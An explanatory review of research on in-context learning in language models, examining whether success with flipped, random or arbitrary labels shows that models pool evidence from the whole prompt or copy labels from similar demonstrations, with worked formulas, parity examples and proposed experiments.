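# Flipped labels and new mappings learned from hundreds of in-context examples: do they show that a language model pools the whole prompt?

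## The experiments and the question they are meant to settle

In-context learning happens when a large language model adapts to a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. If a prompt lists film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and ends with an unlabeled review, the model will usually continue with the correct label. Each labeled review is called a demonstration, or shot, and the final unlabeled review is the query. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write such a prompt as q₁ a₁ … qₖ aₖ q\*, meaning k inputs with their answers, followed by the query.

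Most machine learning stores what it learns in the weights, but in-context learning leaves them unchanged, so its effects disappear if the demonstrations are removed. The model has to learn from the demonstrations afresh each time it answers, and researchers disagree about how it does this.

For some years, prompts could hold only a few demonstrations because a model can take in only a limited number of tokens (words or bits of words) at once. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that made in-context learning widely known in 2020, could take in 2,048, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024) report in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* that later models can take in 128,000 tokens, and some a million. They calculate that 128,000 tokens can hold 5,386 demonstrations from BANKING77, a set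 of short messages from bank customers, but only 220 from a set of news articles with summaries. "Few-shot" means up to a few dozen demonstrations, and "many-shot" means hundreds or thousands.

A thousand demonstrations hold far more evidence about the rule behind the labels than ten do, and they are also far more likely to include one that closely resembles the query. Because both change at once, the results are harder to explain.

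### One prompt with three sets of labels

Many of the experiments alter the labels and leave the inputs alone. Take a sentiment prompt with three demonstrations and a query, and give it three different sets of labels:

| Text in the prompt | Ordinary labels | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film." | positive | negative | bar |
| "Two hours I will never get back." | negative | positive | foo |
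| "The cast is superb." | positive | negative | bar |
| "Dull from start to finish." (query) | ? | ? | ? |
| *Answer that fits the demonstrations* | negative | positive | foo |
| *Answer that fits the ordinary meaning of the words* | negative | negative | none |

A model trained on ordinary text already tends to label a dull film "negative" before it sees any demonstrations, and this tendency is called its pretraining preference. Demonstrations with ordinary labels agree with the preference, so a correct answer doesn't show whether the labels in the prompt had any effect. Flipped labels contradict the preference. When the labels are arbitrary, the preference doesn't help the model choose between them, because nothing in ordinary text connects dull films to a label like "foo".

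Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) used all three versions in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. They flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored the model's answers against the true labels, so a model with 80% accuracy on ordinary prompts would drop to 20% if it followed the flipped labels perfectly. A low score therefore indicates that the model followed the flipped labels, while a high score indicates this in work by other groups, who score against the flipped labels.

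### How the query reads the demonstrations

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. At the position where the model must answer, the network computes a weight wᵢ for every position i up to that point, multiplies each weight by the content vᵢ from position i, and adds up the results, Σ wᵢvᵢ. The weights are never negative and sum to one.

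So a demonstration that gets more weight leaves less for the others. The same formula allows the query position to put nearly all its weight on one demonstration or spread it over five hundred. Each layer also has several attention heads, which are separate copies of this step with their own weights, and one head may concentrate its weight while another spreads it. The network's design therefore doesn't determine whether a model pools the whole prompt, so we have to look at what trained models do.

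A model's internal representation of each demonstration can draw on the demonstrations before it but not on those after it, so the representation of the 200th demonstration's label may contain information from the previous 199. Contextualisation is the change that attention to other demonstrations makes in a demonstration's representation. It complicates the experiments considerably, because a query that attends to a single demonstration may still indirectly receive information from many.

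### The dispute over random labels

The current tests go back to a surprising negative result. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, put 16 demonstrations in each prompt, and replaced every label with a random one from the task's own list. They ran six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters (weights), each in two ways, and counted these as 12 models. Nearly all of them lost between 0 and 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. A model that learns the task from the pairing of inputs and labels should have had a much larger loss.

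Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, most of the models they tried lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, the models that predict the label directly lost 5 to 16. On this reading, the demonstrations show the model what kind of text to expect, which answers are permitted and what format to use. The model then recognises a task it could already do, such as sentiment analysis, and does it as before. Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means capturing the correspondence between inputs and labels, then language models "do not learn new tasks at test time". They allowed that the models do learn in a looser sense, since the demonstrations improve their answers. They also reported exceptions, such as a set of financial news sentences on which random labels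 lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave the two possibilities names. Task recognition is what Min and colleagues describe: the model identifies a familiar task and applies what it has from pretraining. Task learning means picking up a new input-label mapping from the pairs themselves. The definition of the first is quite exact. Under task recognition alone,

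p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ}),

where x is the query, y its label and the xᵢ and yᵢ are the demonstrations. The right-hand side has the inputs in one heap and the labels in another. Shuffle the labels among the reviews and the prediction stays the same.

Pan and colleagues then measured task recognition and task learning separately on 16 classification datasets, using random labels to isolate recognition and arbitrary ones (numbers, letters or symbols) to isolate learning. Accuracy with random labels was above chance even for the smallest models and changed little with model size or the number of demonstrations, which went up to 32. Accuracy with arbitrary labels rose with both. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of models from Meta, did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones. Min and colleagues' result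 was therefore real, but most of their models were small, and task learning shows up mainly in large ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, add that the two abilities compete during training.

The most direct reply came from Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. They repeated the random-label experiment with every number of demonstrations from zero to the most that fit in the model's context, and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. Their main measure is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, averaged over many prompts. Accuracy only measures whether the correct label is the most probable one, so if its probability falls from 95% to 60% in a two-way choice, accuracy does not change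 but the log-likelihood drops sharply.

For LLaMA-2-70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, random labels lowered the log-likelihood by 0.51 on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and by 0.80 on AG News, where the model sorts news items into four topics. With natural logarithms this means that the typical probability of the correct label shrank to about 60% of its former value on the first and about 45% on the second. Kossen and colleagues list four reasons why Min and colleagues could have missed effects of this size:

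- they did not look at probabilities;
- they stopped at 16 demonstrations, and the damage grows with the length of the prompt;
- only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and larger models react more;
- on some tasks their models were close to guessing anyway, which leaves little for bad labels to spoil.

The first reason matters little for the large model, LLaMA-2-70B, because its plain accuracy also fell sharply, by 34.8 points on SST-2 and 24.4 on AG News. Model size and prompt length seem to matter more here, since the prompts behind these figures held up to 140 demonstrations for SST-2 and 45 for AG News. Probabilities are more useful with weaker models. Falcon-7B-Instruct, a tenth of the size, lost only 3.6 points of accuracy on SST-2, within the range that Min and colleagues called marginal, but its log-likelihood fell by 0.13, about thirteen times the standard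 error.

Another detail favours the reply. Kossen and colleagues drew their random labels from the training set, so common labels stayed common. Min and colleagues mostly gave every label an equal chance, and when they preserved the label frequencies, performance fell even less. The reply therefore found a larger drop even though its randomisation should have been milder.

It also has weaknesses. On the tasks that ask whether two sentences mean the same or whether one follows from the other, the smaller models often failed to beat guessing even with correct labels, so the comparison is worthless there. Even LLaMA-2-70B showed a gap of just 0.04 on one of these tasks, MRPC. And 140 demonstrations barely counts as many-shot. Still, the results make it hard to maintain that the pairing of inputs and labels does not matter for large models on ordinary classification tasks.

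### Why flipped labels and new mappings are stricter tests

Experiments with random labels cannot show a model learning a new mapping, because the labels contain no rule to learn. Given such a prompt, an ideal learner might sensibly fall back on its pretraining preference, so a small loss of accuracy is compatible with excellent learning. A large loss is also ambiguous. As Kossen and colleagues point out, any sound method becomes less certain when its data are noisy, and a capable model might even detect that the answers are random and imitate that.

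Flipped labels follow a consistent rule. In a task with two classes, random labels are right about half the time, and Wei and colleagues note that flipping 50% of the labels amounts to randomising them. When all the labels are flipped, every demonstration contradicts the pretraining preference. A model that follows the flipped pairing will call the dull film "positive", while one that ignores it will answer "negative". Whether small models can follow the pairing is disputed. Wei and colleagues report that large models can, but Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found no override of the pretraining preference in few-shot prompts to models of 1 to 12 billion parameters.

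Arbitrary labels remove the preference, so a model that ignores how inputs and labels are paired can only guess. But the model may already be able to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and learn from the prompt only which nonsense word goes with which sentiment. Pan and colleagues roughly concede this, writing that matching the demonstrations to concepts from pretraining could count as an advanced form of task recognition. A novel mapping is meant to rule this out, because the model cannot have seen the rule in training. Kossen and colleagues built such a task from their own private messages, asking the model which of two co-authors wrote a given line.

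### Two explanations of the same answer

Suppose a model has 500 flipped demonstrations in its prompt and answers "positive" to "Dull from start to finish." How did it produce that answer?

On the nearest-neighbour account, the model found the demonstrations most like the query, perhaps "A dull, endless film" with the label "positive", and copied that label or averaged the labels of a few such neighbours. It did this without inferring that the labels were flipped. On the whole-prompt aggregation account, the prediction depends on evidence combined from many demonstrations, including ones unlike the query. Praise for a comedy's cast, labelled "negative", then counts as evidence for labelling the dull film "positive". Both accounts therefore predict the same answer, "positive".

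Success on flipped labels does not prove that a model pools the whole prompt. It rules out a model that ignores the labels, but not one that looks up similar examples and copies their labels. Long prompts suit such a model because they contain more examples close to the input. New mappings have the same weakness wherever similar inputs tend to share a label. For example, a private message may resemble an earlier one by the same author, so a model could label it by copying the earlier label.

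Researchers have defended both views. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, argue that long prompts help mainly by giving the model more demonstrations to retrieve from. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, describe a related proposal by Cho and colleagues, that the model attends to the labels of inputs similar to the query and copies them. Bakalova and colleagues' own experiments on Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, suggest instead that the representations of demonstrations first take in information from earlier ones, and later layers combine them to identify the task. Zou and colleagues suspect that the answer varies with the task. They distinguish "similar-sample learning", where the closest examples are enough, from "all-sample learning", where the model needs the whole set, and they class most classification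 tasks as similar-sample learning. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) is consistent with this distinction, since it finds that choosing similar demonstrations fails on multi-step reasoning.

This debate tends to mix two questions: whether the model must pool many demonstrations to answer as it does, and whether the evidence rules out nearest-neighbour retrieval. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. A model that averages the labels of the forty most similar reviews is pooling many demonstrations, but it is still doing nearest-neighbour retrieval. Another model might find "The cast is superb" marked "negative", infer from that line alone that the labels are swapped, and apply the swap to the review of the dull film. That model would be neither retrieving a similar case nor pooling demonstrations. Accuracy on flipped labels is not enough to distinguish these models.

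## What each account predicts, and which tests can tell them apart

The two accounts overlap when described in words, so we use formulas to make it easier to see which experiments could separate them. Suppose a prompt holds n demonstrations. The model represents each input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space, with similar inputs close together. Let xᵢ be the point for the i-th demonstration's input and x the point for the query. Let yᵢ be the i-th label, with +1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and ŷ the prediction.

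### Copying the closest demonstration

The simplest form of the nearest-neighbour account uses a single demonstration:

ŷ = yⱼ, where j is the demonstration with the smallest distance ‖x − xⱼ‖.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, prove that a single attention layer can approximate this rule as closely as one likes. The layer gives each demonstration a similarity score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. If the layer multiplies all the scores by a large enough number, the closest demonstration gets nearly all the weight, even if its score was only slightly higher than the others.

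Li and colleagues also prove that gradient descent, the standard training method, finds this solution. In the simplest version of their set-up, the inputs are random points on a sphere and the labels are coin flips, so there is no general rule to learn, and the training target is always the closest demonstration's label. The trained layer still acts like a copier on other data from the sphere, provided that demonstrations with a different label are clearly farther away than the closest one. But the proof covers only one simplified layer, with a special starting point, trained to copy its nearest neighbour. It shows that attention can copy, but not whether a model trained on ordinary text does.

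A more cautious copier would take a majority vote of the K closest demonstrations, but this is harder. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought*, show that for odd K from 3 to n − 2, a one-layer transformer cannot do it in one pass. Whatever its weights, it answers some prompt wrongly, because a majority vote gives equal weight to the K closest and none to the next one, while softmax weights fall off gradually. It can succeed if it first produces K − 1 intermediate steps, picking out one neighbour at a time and masking those it has already used. The theorem doesn't apply to language models, which have dozens of layers, but it does suggest that a single attention head will more naturally produce a graded vote than a count of the top few.

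### A vote weighted by similarity

The graded vote has a standard formula:

ŷ = Σ K(x, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σ K(x, xᵢ).

Here K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, rather than a number of neighbours. Statisticians call the method kernel regression, or the Nadaraya-Watson estimator. With the usual kernels, the weights are never negative and sum to one, like attention weights. Standard attention is a case of this formula. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) gives the kernel as exp(q·k/√d), where q is a vector computed at the query, k is one computed at the demonstration, and d is the number of entries in each vector.

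A kernel also has a width, which determines how fast the weights fall with distance. In an illustrative example, three demonstrations lie at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the query, and only the closest has the label "positive". The kernel is exp(−r²/h), where r is the distance and h sets the width.

| Width h | Weight on the closest ("positive") | Weight on the second ("negative") | Weight on the third ("negative") | Answer |
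|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | positive |
| 5 | 57% | 31% | 12% | positive, narrowly |
| 500 | 34% | 33% | 33% | negative |

With a small width, the formula copies one neighbour, and with a large width, it averages everything in the prompt. A model with an intermediate width does some of both.

The best width for the attention window depends on the task. *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) studied a single softmax attention unit trained to predict numbers from demonstrations. The best window was wider when the training functions changed slowly or their labels were noisy, and narrower when the functions changed quickly. Averaging over a wide window cancels noise but includes labels from places where the function has a different value. The best unit weights all demonstrations equally if every training function is constant, whereas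 it attends only to the nearest one if the functions change very rapidly. The same unit can therefore look like a copier or an averager, depending on its training data.

Collins and colleagues also found that the unit learns which inputs to treat as close. When only some directions in the space affected the labels, the best unit ignored the rest. In a sentiment task, if a model measures distance mostly by sentiment, then every hostile review is close to "Dull from start to finish", whatever film it describes, and a similarity vote could draw on half the prompt.

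Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, argue from a theorem and an experiment that language models predict labels by a kernel vote. The theorem treats text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a source that moves between unseen states and emits a word at each. An ideal Bayesian reasoner, which updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, reads n demonstrations and predicts the next label. As n grows, its prediction approaches a kernel vote but doesn't fully reach it. Part of the gap shrinks with n, and the bound on the rest depends on how far the task differs from the pretraining text. The theorem is therefore weakest for flipped labels and new mappings, which differ most from that text.

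In the experiment, they used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and film-review sentences from SST-2. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, they weighted each demonstration in the formula by the attention the head gave it, then calculated the vote. The best head's vote matched the model's answer 89.2% of the time.

Some of this agreement is expected, because two predictors that are both usually right will often agree. GPT-J was right on 89.6% of cases by the paper's account and the head's vote on 86.4%, so they would agree about 79% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. The observed agreement was ten points higher, which is real evidence, but it comes from the best of 448 heads. On five other datasets, the best head for each task reached between 63% and 84%. The labels were also ordinary ones, and a good match doesn't show whether the vote was narrow or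 wide. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory cannot explain two facts. The order of the demonstrations affects the answer, although order can't affect a vote, and models often still do well with random labels, which should ruin a vote.

### One rule from all the demonstrations

The alternative has two steps. The model first estimates a rule f from all n demonstrations and then applies it to the query, so that ŷ = f(x). Fitting a straight line is the simplest example. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes an attention network built to compute the least-squares line, the one that makes the squared errors smallest:

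ŷ = ȳ + (C / V)(x − x̄).

Here x̄ and ȳ are the average input and output, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is the covariance of inputs and outputs. All four are averages over the whole prompt, and the query is used only in the last step.

Suppose the demonstrations pair 1 with 3, 2 with 5, 3 with 7 and 4 with 9, and the query is 10. Then x̄ = 2.5, ȳ = 6, V = 1.25 and C = 2.5, so the prediction is 6 + (2.5 / 1.25) × (10 − 2.5) = 21. Copying the answer from the closest demonstration gives 9. A similarity vote of any width gives at most 9, because an average with non-negative weights cannot exceed the largest number being averaged.

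*Ordinary Least Squares as an Attention Mechanism* (Goulet Coulombe, 2025) shows that least squares, like a vote, can be written as a weighted sum of the labels. The weights depend on how the query relates to each demonstration. In the example above, the weights on the four outputs are −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5, which gives −6 − 2.5 + 7 + 22.5 = 21. Unlike in a vote, some of the weights are negative, so a demonstration on the opposite side from the query counts against its own label, which Goulet Coulombe says "no nearest-neighbor rule can do".

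With flipped labels, a minus sign of this kind would let "The cast is superb", marked "negative", count towards "positive" for the dull film. In a similarity vote, that example can only add a little to "negative".

The distinction can vanish inside a single formula. Linear attention is attention without the softmax step, and theorists often study it because it is simple. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, use it for one of their two models. Leaving out constants, and with M for a matrix of trained weights, its prediction is

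ŷ = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · Mx) = (Σ yᵢ xᵢ) · Mx.

The left side weights each label by its input's similarity to the query. The right side first merges the demonstrations into one summary vector, which the layer then applies to the query. The two sides are equal, so the question of whether this layer retrieves or infers a rule has no answer. It pools the whole prompt either way, and as Collins and colleagues note, it cannot narrow its window, because rescaling M leaves the relative weights unchanged. The kernel in Han and colleagues' theorem is of the same type. It multiplies two vectors through an inverse covariance matrix, much as least squares does, so it can be negative, while the exponential in softmax attention cannot. Their theorem and experiment therefore use different kinds of "kernel regression", and only the one in the experiment is a plain similarity vote.

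A predictor can also combine a rule with a local vote. Craig and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised learning pays attention*, do this for ordinary statistical data, with no language model involved:

ŷ = (1 − m) ŷ_global + m ŷ_local.

The first part is a model fitted to all the data, the second is a model fitted with extra weight on cases similar to the query, and m sets how much each contributes. The mixture beat the first model alone on 11 of 12 public datasets. To measure similarity, they train a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on the whole dataset, and count two cases as similar if they often end up in the same final branch. Distant cases therefore affect the prediction even when their weight is tiny, because they help determine which cases count as close. Contextualisation could have the same effect in a language model, and the examples closest to the query would then depend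 on the rest of the prompt.

### Why a successful flip decides little

In the formulas for copying, the similarity vote, least squares and linear attention, replacing every yᵢ with −yᵢ changes ŷ to −ŷ, as long as the weights don't depend on the labels. A flipped answer on its own is therefore consistent with all four.

The way flipping grows with the number of demonstrations is less informative than one might hope, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model starts out 95% sure that the dull film is "negative". Its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "negative" divided by the probability of "positive", are ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the model pools the prompt and each flipped demonstration lowers the log-odds by 0.05, it is evenly split after about 59 demonstrations and 95% sure of "positive" after about 118.

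A copier might follow the flipped labels only if the prompt contains a close neighbour of the query. If each demonstration has a 1% chance of being a close neighbour, the chance that n demonstrations include at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Demonstrations | Pooling model: probability of the flipped answer | Copier: chance of a close neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 30 | 19% | 26% |
| 59 | 50% | 45% |
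| 118 | 95% | 69% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% |

Both columns rise, but the pooling model starts slowly and then climbs steeply, while the copier gains most at the beginning. Perfect data would distinguish these shapes, but nobody knows the two inputs, 0.05 and 1%, in advance. If the chance of a close neighbour is 2.5% instead of 1%, the copier also reaches 95% at 118 demonstrations. Real queries also differ in how strong the preference is and how many neighbours they have, and averaging over them blurs both curves.

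Needing many demonstrations doesn't prove pooling either. An ideal learner might consider only two possibilities, ordinary labels and flipped labels, and expect 5% of labels to be errors in either case. Each flipped demonstration would then be 19 times as likely under the second possibility, raising its log-odds by 2.94. Starting from the same 95% probability of ordinary labels, the learner would be evenly split after one demonstration and 95% sure of the flip after two. A model that needs 118 either gives the flip a very low starting probability or isn't inferring a flip at all.

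### Parity, where the neighbours mislead

To separate copying from rule-learning, we need a task where the inputs most similar to the query have the wrong label for it. In parity, the classic case, the input is a string of bits (0s and 1s), and the label depends on whether the number of 1s is even or odd, so changing any one bit changes the label.

Suppose the label depends on whether an 8-bit string contains an odd or even number of 1s, and the prompt shows 100 of the 256 possible strings, chosen at random. The model is then asked about one of the others. Eight strings differ from that one by a single bit, and there is about a 98% chance that the prompt includes at least one of them. These neighbours always have the opposite label. In nearly all the remaining cases, the closest demonstration is two bits away and has the right label. A model that copies the label of the closest demonstration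 would therefore score about 2%, far worse than guessing, while a model that has found the rule would score 100%.

A wider vote does no better. Suppose the weight of a demonstration shrinks by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each bit in which it differs from the query, which is how a Gaussian (bell-shaped) kernel behaves on such strings. If the prompt shows all 255 other strings, the votes for the right answer minus the votes for the wrong one come to

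(1 − γ)⁸ − 1,

which is negative for every γ above zero. The vote is wrong at every width, even with the entire table of answers except one in the prompt.

More flexible methods also have trouble. In *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux consider predictors in which a learning algorithm assigns each demonstration a weight that can be positive or negative. If the kernels are Gaussians of equal width centred on the inputs, such a predictor needs at least 2^(d−1) demonstrations with non-zero weights to label every d-bit string correctly. For 8 bits that is 128, so 100 demonstrations cannot be enough. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends the difficulty to all kernels that are unaffected by rotating the space. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) covers every kernel method, but for a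 wider family of tasks in which the label depends on the parity of some subset of the bits. To guarantee an expected squared error of at most ε on every task in the family, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2^d demonstrations. With ε at 0.1 and 8 bits, that is 231 of the 256 strings.

Learning the rule takes far fewer demonstrations. Suppose the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the 8 bits, and the prompt contains eight demonstrations, each with a single 1 in a different position. Each demonstration reveals whether one bit counts. To label the query 11111111, the model needs all eight. It can't copy the label of the closest one, because all eight are equally far from the query. Success would be very clear evidence that the model pools the whole prompt.

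A model might recognise ordinary parity from pretraining instead of learning it from the prompt, so parity over a hidden subset of the bits is a safer test. A model that recognises parity could also take one neighbour, count the bits that differ and switch the label if the count is odd, which is neither copying nor pooling. Failure is ambiguous too, because a model might combine every demonstration and still be bad at counting bits, but the score helps separate these cases. A model that miscounts should score around 50%, and one that copies a neighbour's label around 2%. Bengio and colleagues describe something similar in a support vector machine, a common kernel method, which can fit its training strings perfectly and yet predict close to the opposite of parity on new ones.

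Linear classification is a much weaker test, because a model could do well on a new linear rule by copying the labels of nearby examples. A linear rule adds up the input's features, each multiplied by its own weight, and compares the total with a threshold. Points on the same side of the threshold share a label, so most close neighbours agree. Copying does fairly well even on short strings, where the boundary is never far away. If the label is "foo" for eight-bit strings with five or more 1s and "bar" for the rest, about 73% of the pairs that differ by one bit have the same label, compared with none for parity. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) checks for this kind of copying by comparing language models with a nearest-neighbour baseline on Boolean functions, which map strings of bits to one of two labels.

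### Tests that can separate the accounts

The formulas suggest five kinds of experiment. The middle column below assumes a narrow similarity vote, since a very wide one is already a form of aggregation.

| Experiment | If the model takes a narrow similarity vote | If the model infers one rule from all demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the demonstrations closest to the query | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy falls no more than after removing the same number at random |
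| Choose a query far from every demonstration | The answer stays within the range of the labels shown | The answer continues the rule |
| Add a demonstration very unlike the query | It has little effect, and only in favour of its own label | It can move the answer towards the other label |
| Compare the model with a fitted nearest-neighbour baseline | The model errs on the same queries as the baseline | The model is often right where the baseline is wrong |
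| Let the query attend only to its closest demonstrations | Little changes | Accuracy falls |

Removing neighbours is the easiest test to run, but the experimenter has to decide which demonstrations count as close. If the experimenter measures closeness by shared vocabulary and the model relies on sentiment, the real neighbours stay in the prompt and the model will wrongly appear not to depend on them. Removal also shortens the prompt and may change the balance of labels, so a fair comparison removes the same number of random demonstrations with the same labels. Stable accuracy is evidence only against a vote among a few close neighbours, because a vote among many could give the same answer without the closest ones.

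Distant queries work best with numbers or bit strings, where distance has a clear meaning. Distance is much less clear for text such as film reviews. A restaurant review is far from 500 film reviews in topic but may be very close to them in sentiment. In numerical tasks, however, several rules can fit the same demonstrations but give different answers outside their range, so an unexpected answer may come from a different rule rather than from copying.

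Adding a demonstration unlike the query directly tests for Goulet Coulombe's negative weights. The prompt must already contain both labels, because if every demonstration is praise marked "negative", the rule "always answer negative" fits the demonstrations as well as swapping the labels does, and following it would not be an error.

Beating a nearest-neighbour baseline proves little if the baseline has a poor measure of distance or a badly chosen width. The fairest baseline measures distance with the language model's own internal representations and tunes the width on separate data. The test should also compare answers query by query, because two predictors can both score 85% while making quite different mistakes, and most of the evidence comes from the queries the baseline gets wrong.

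An experimenter can restrict attention inside the model by limiting which demonstrations the query position attends to and, separately, by stopping the demonstrations from attending to one another. Limiting the query alone is not enough, because the demonstrations it still attends to may already carry information from the others through contextualisation. Blocking both routes prevents this, but the model then runs in a way it never did during training, so a drop in accuracy may come from this disruption rather than from the loss of evidence.

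## Experiments with flipped labels

With two labels, a score near 50% is hard to interpret, whether researchers compare the answers with the true labels or the flipped ones. A model can get 50% by guessing or by swapping its answer on half the reviews.

In the experiments below, each prompt uses the same flipped mapping in every demonstration, so a model can pass the test by copying labels from similar demonstrations. The experiments mainly measure how much evidence it takes to overcome a pretraining preference, and whether any of the preference remains afterwards.

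### Accuracy below chance

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex from OpenAI, and PaLM and Flan-PaLM from Google. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class, for a total of 32 in a task with two labels, and each model answered 100 test questions per task. The tasks included sentiment in film reviews and financial news, hate speech, duplicate questions and textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another). They flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations, from none to all, and scored the models' answers against the true labels.

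Flipping every label in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, from 90.3% to 22.5%. If the model had reversed all its original answers, its accuracy would have been 9.7%, so it followed the new mapping on most queries but not all. The accuracy of PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with extra training on instructions, never fell below chance.

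Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override a pretraining preference, but their definition of "large" is partly circular. The biggest GPT-3 model seems to have 175 billion parameters, more than the 62 billion of the middle-sized PaLM model, but they class it as small because it behaves like the small ones. It also scored only at chance on duplicate questions and entailment with ordinary labels. Because it had no reliable answers to swap on those tasks, they pull its average towards 50% whatever the labels in the prompt.

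They also compared flipped labels with arbitrary ones ("foo" and "bar"), this time scoring the answers against the labels in the prompt. Accuracy was nearly always higher with the arbitrary labels. The largest difference was 74 percentage points, for text-curie-001 on film reviews, where it scored 94% with arbitrary labels and therefore about 20% with flipped ones.

The inputs are the same in both cases, and so are the demonstrations closest to the query, so a model that only copied the label of a similar review would copy "positive" as easily as "foo". The 74-point difference therefore means that text-curie-001 could learn from the pairs, but its pretraining preference outweighed them when the labels already had meanings.

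The exception was the task of sorting sentences into subjective and objective ones, where accuracy against the true labels fell in every model family and at every size. Wei and colleagues had no explanation. The models may have had only a weak preference for the true labels, since the words "subjective" and "objective" probably appear near examples of such sentences much less often than "positive" appears near praise.

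### Equal accuracy with lower confidence

Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. As with random labels, they tested every number of demonstrations that fits in the model's context, and scored the answers against the flipped labels. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy was with flipped labels than with ordinary ones, for the longest prompts. A value near zero means the model learned the flipped mapping about as well as the ordinary one. Falcon is a family of models from the Technology Innovation Institute.

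| Model | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Financial news | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34 | −3 | 15 | 47 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 14 | 1 | 12 | 37 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 2 | 1 | 13 | 51 |
| Falcon 7B | 49 | 39 | 34 | 63 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 63 | 46 | 48 | 71 |
| Falcon 40B | 15 | 17 | 36 | 58 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 29 | 30 | 45 | 49 |

Each value is an average over 100 runs, with a standard error of 1 to 7 points. LLaMA-2 7B did as well with flipped labels as with ordinary ones on subjective sentences, though it is smaller than any model Wei and colleagues would call large. On film reviews, flipping the labels lowered its score by 34 points but barely lowered that of the 70-billion-parameter version.

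In the two right-hand columns, Kossen and colleagues rotated the labels instead of swapping them, because financial news has three labels and news topics have four. For news topics, "world" became "sports", "sports" became "business", "business" became "science and technology", and "science and technology" became "world". A model can infer a two-way swap from one example, but a rotation leaves it more possibilities to rule out, and the news-topic prompts held at most 45 demonstrations. That may explain why even the largest model lost 51 points.

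The main argument of Kossen and colleagues concerns the model's confidence, which they measure with entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible labels, where p is each label's probability. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 when it is evenly split between two labels. With flipped labels, the entropy of LLaMA-2 70B was higher by 0.17 on film reviews, 0.10 on subjective sentences, 0.26 on hate speech, 0.40 on financial news and 1.00 on news topics.

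In the hate-speech result, accuracy doesn't reveal a large difference in the model's uncertainty. Accuracy with the two kinds of labels was the same to within 3 points, but the entropy gap was 0.26, which is large for a two-way choice. A gap of that size would result, for example, if the probability of the favoured label fell from 90% to about 73%.

Entropy alone can mislead, because a model that confidently gives the old answer also has low entropy. With flipped labels, Falcon 7B lost 34 points of accuracy on financial news while its entropy rose by just 0.02. The log-likelihood avoids this problem because it depends on the probability of the label that is correct given the prompt. For LLaMA-2 70B, the log-likelihood was 0.08 lower with flipped labels on film reviews and 0.90 lower on news topics. This means the typical probability of the right answer was about 92% of its ordinary value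 on film reviews and 41% on news topics.

Kossen and colleagues checked several other explanations for the gap. It remained after they rescaled the probabilities with a standard method that corrects for a model's general bias towards certain labels. They also swapped the labels in their task of telling two authors' private messages apart, where the model can't have much of a preference. Accuracy hardly changed there, and the differences in entropy were much smaller than on most other tasks. The gap elsewhere therefore probably comes from the pretraining preference rather than a general difficulty with swapped labels.

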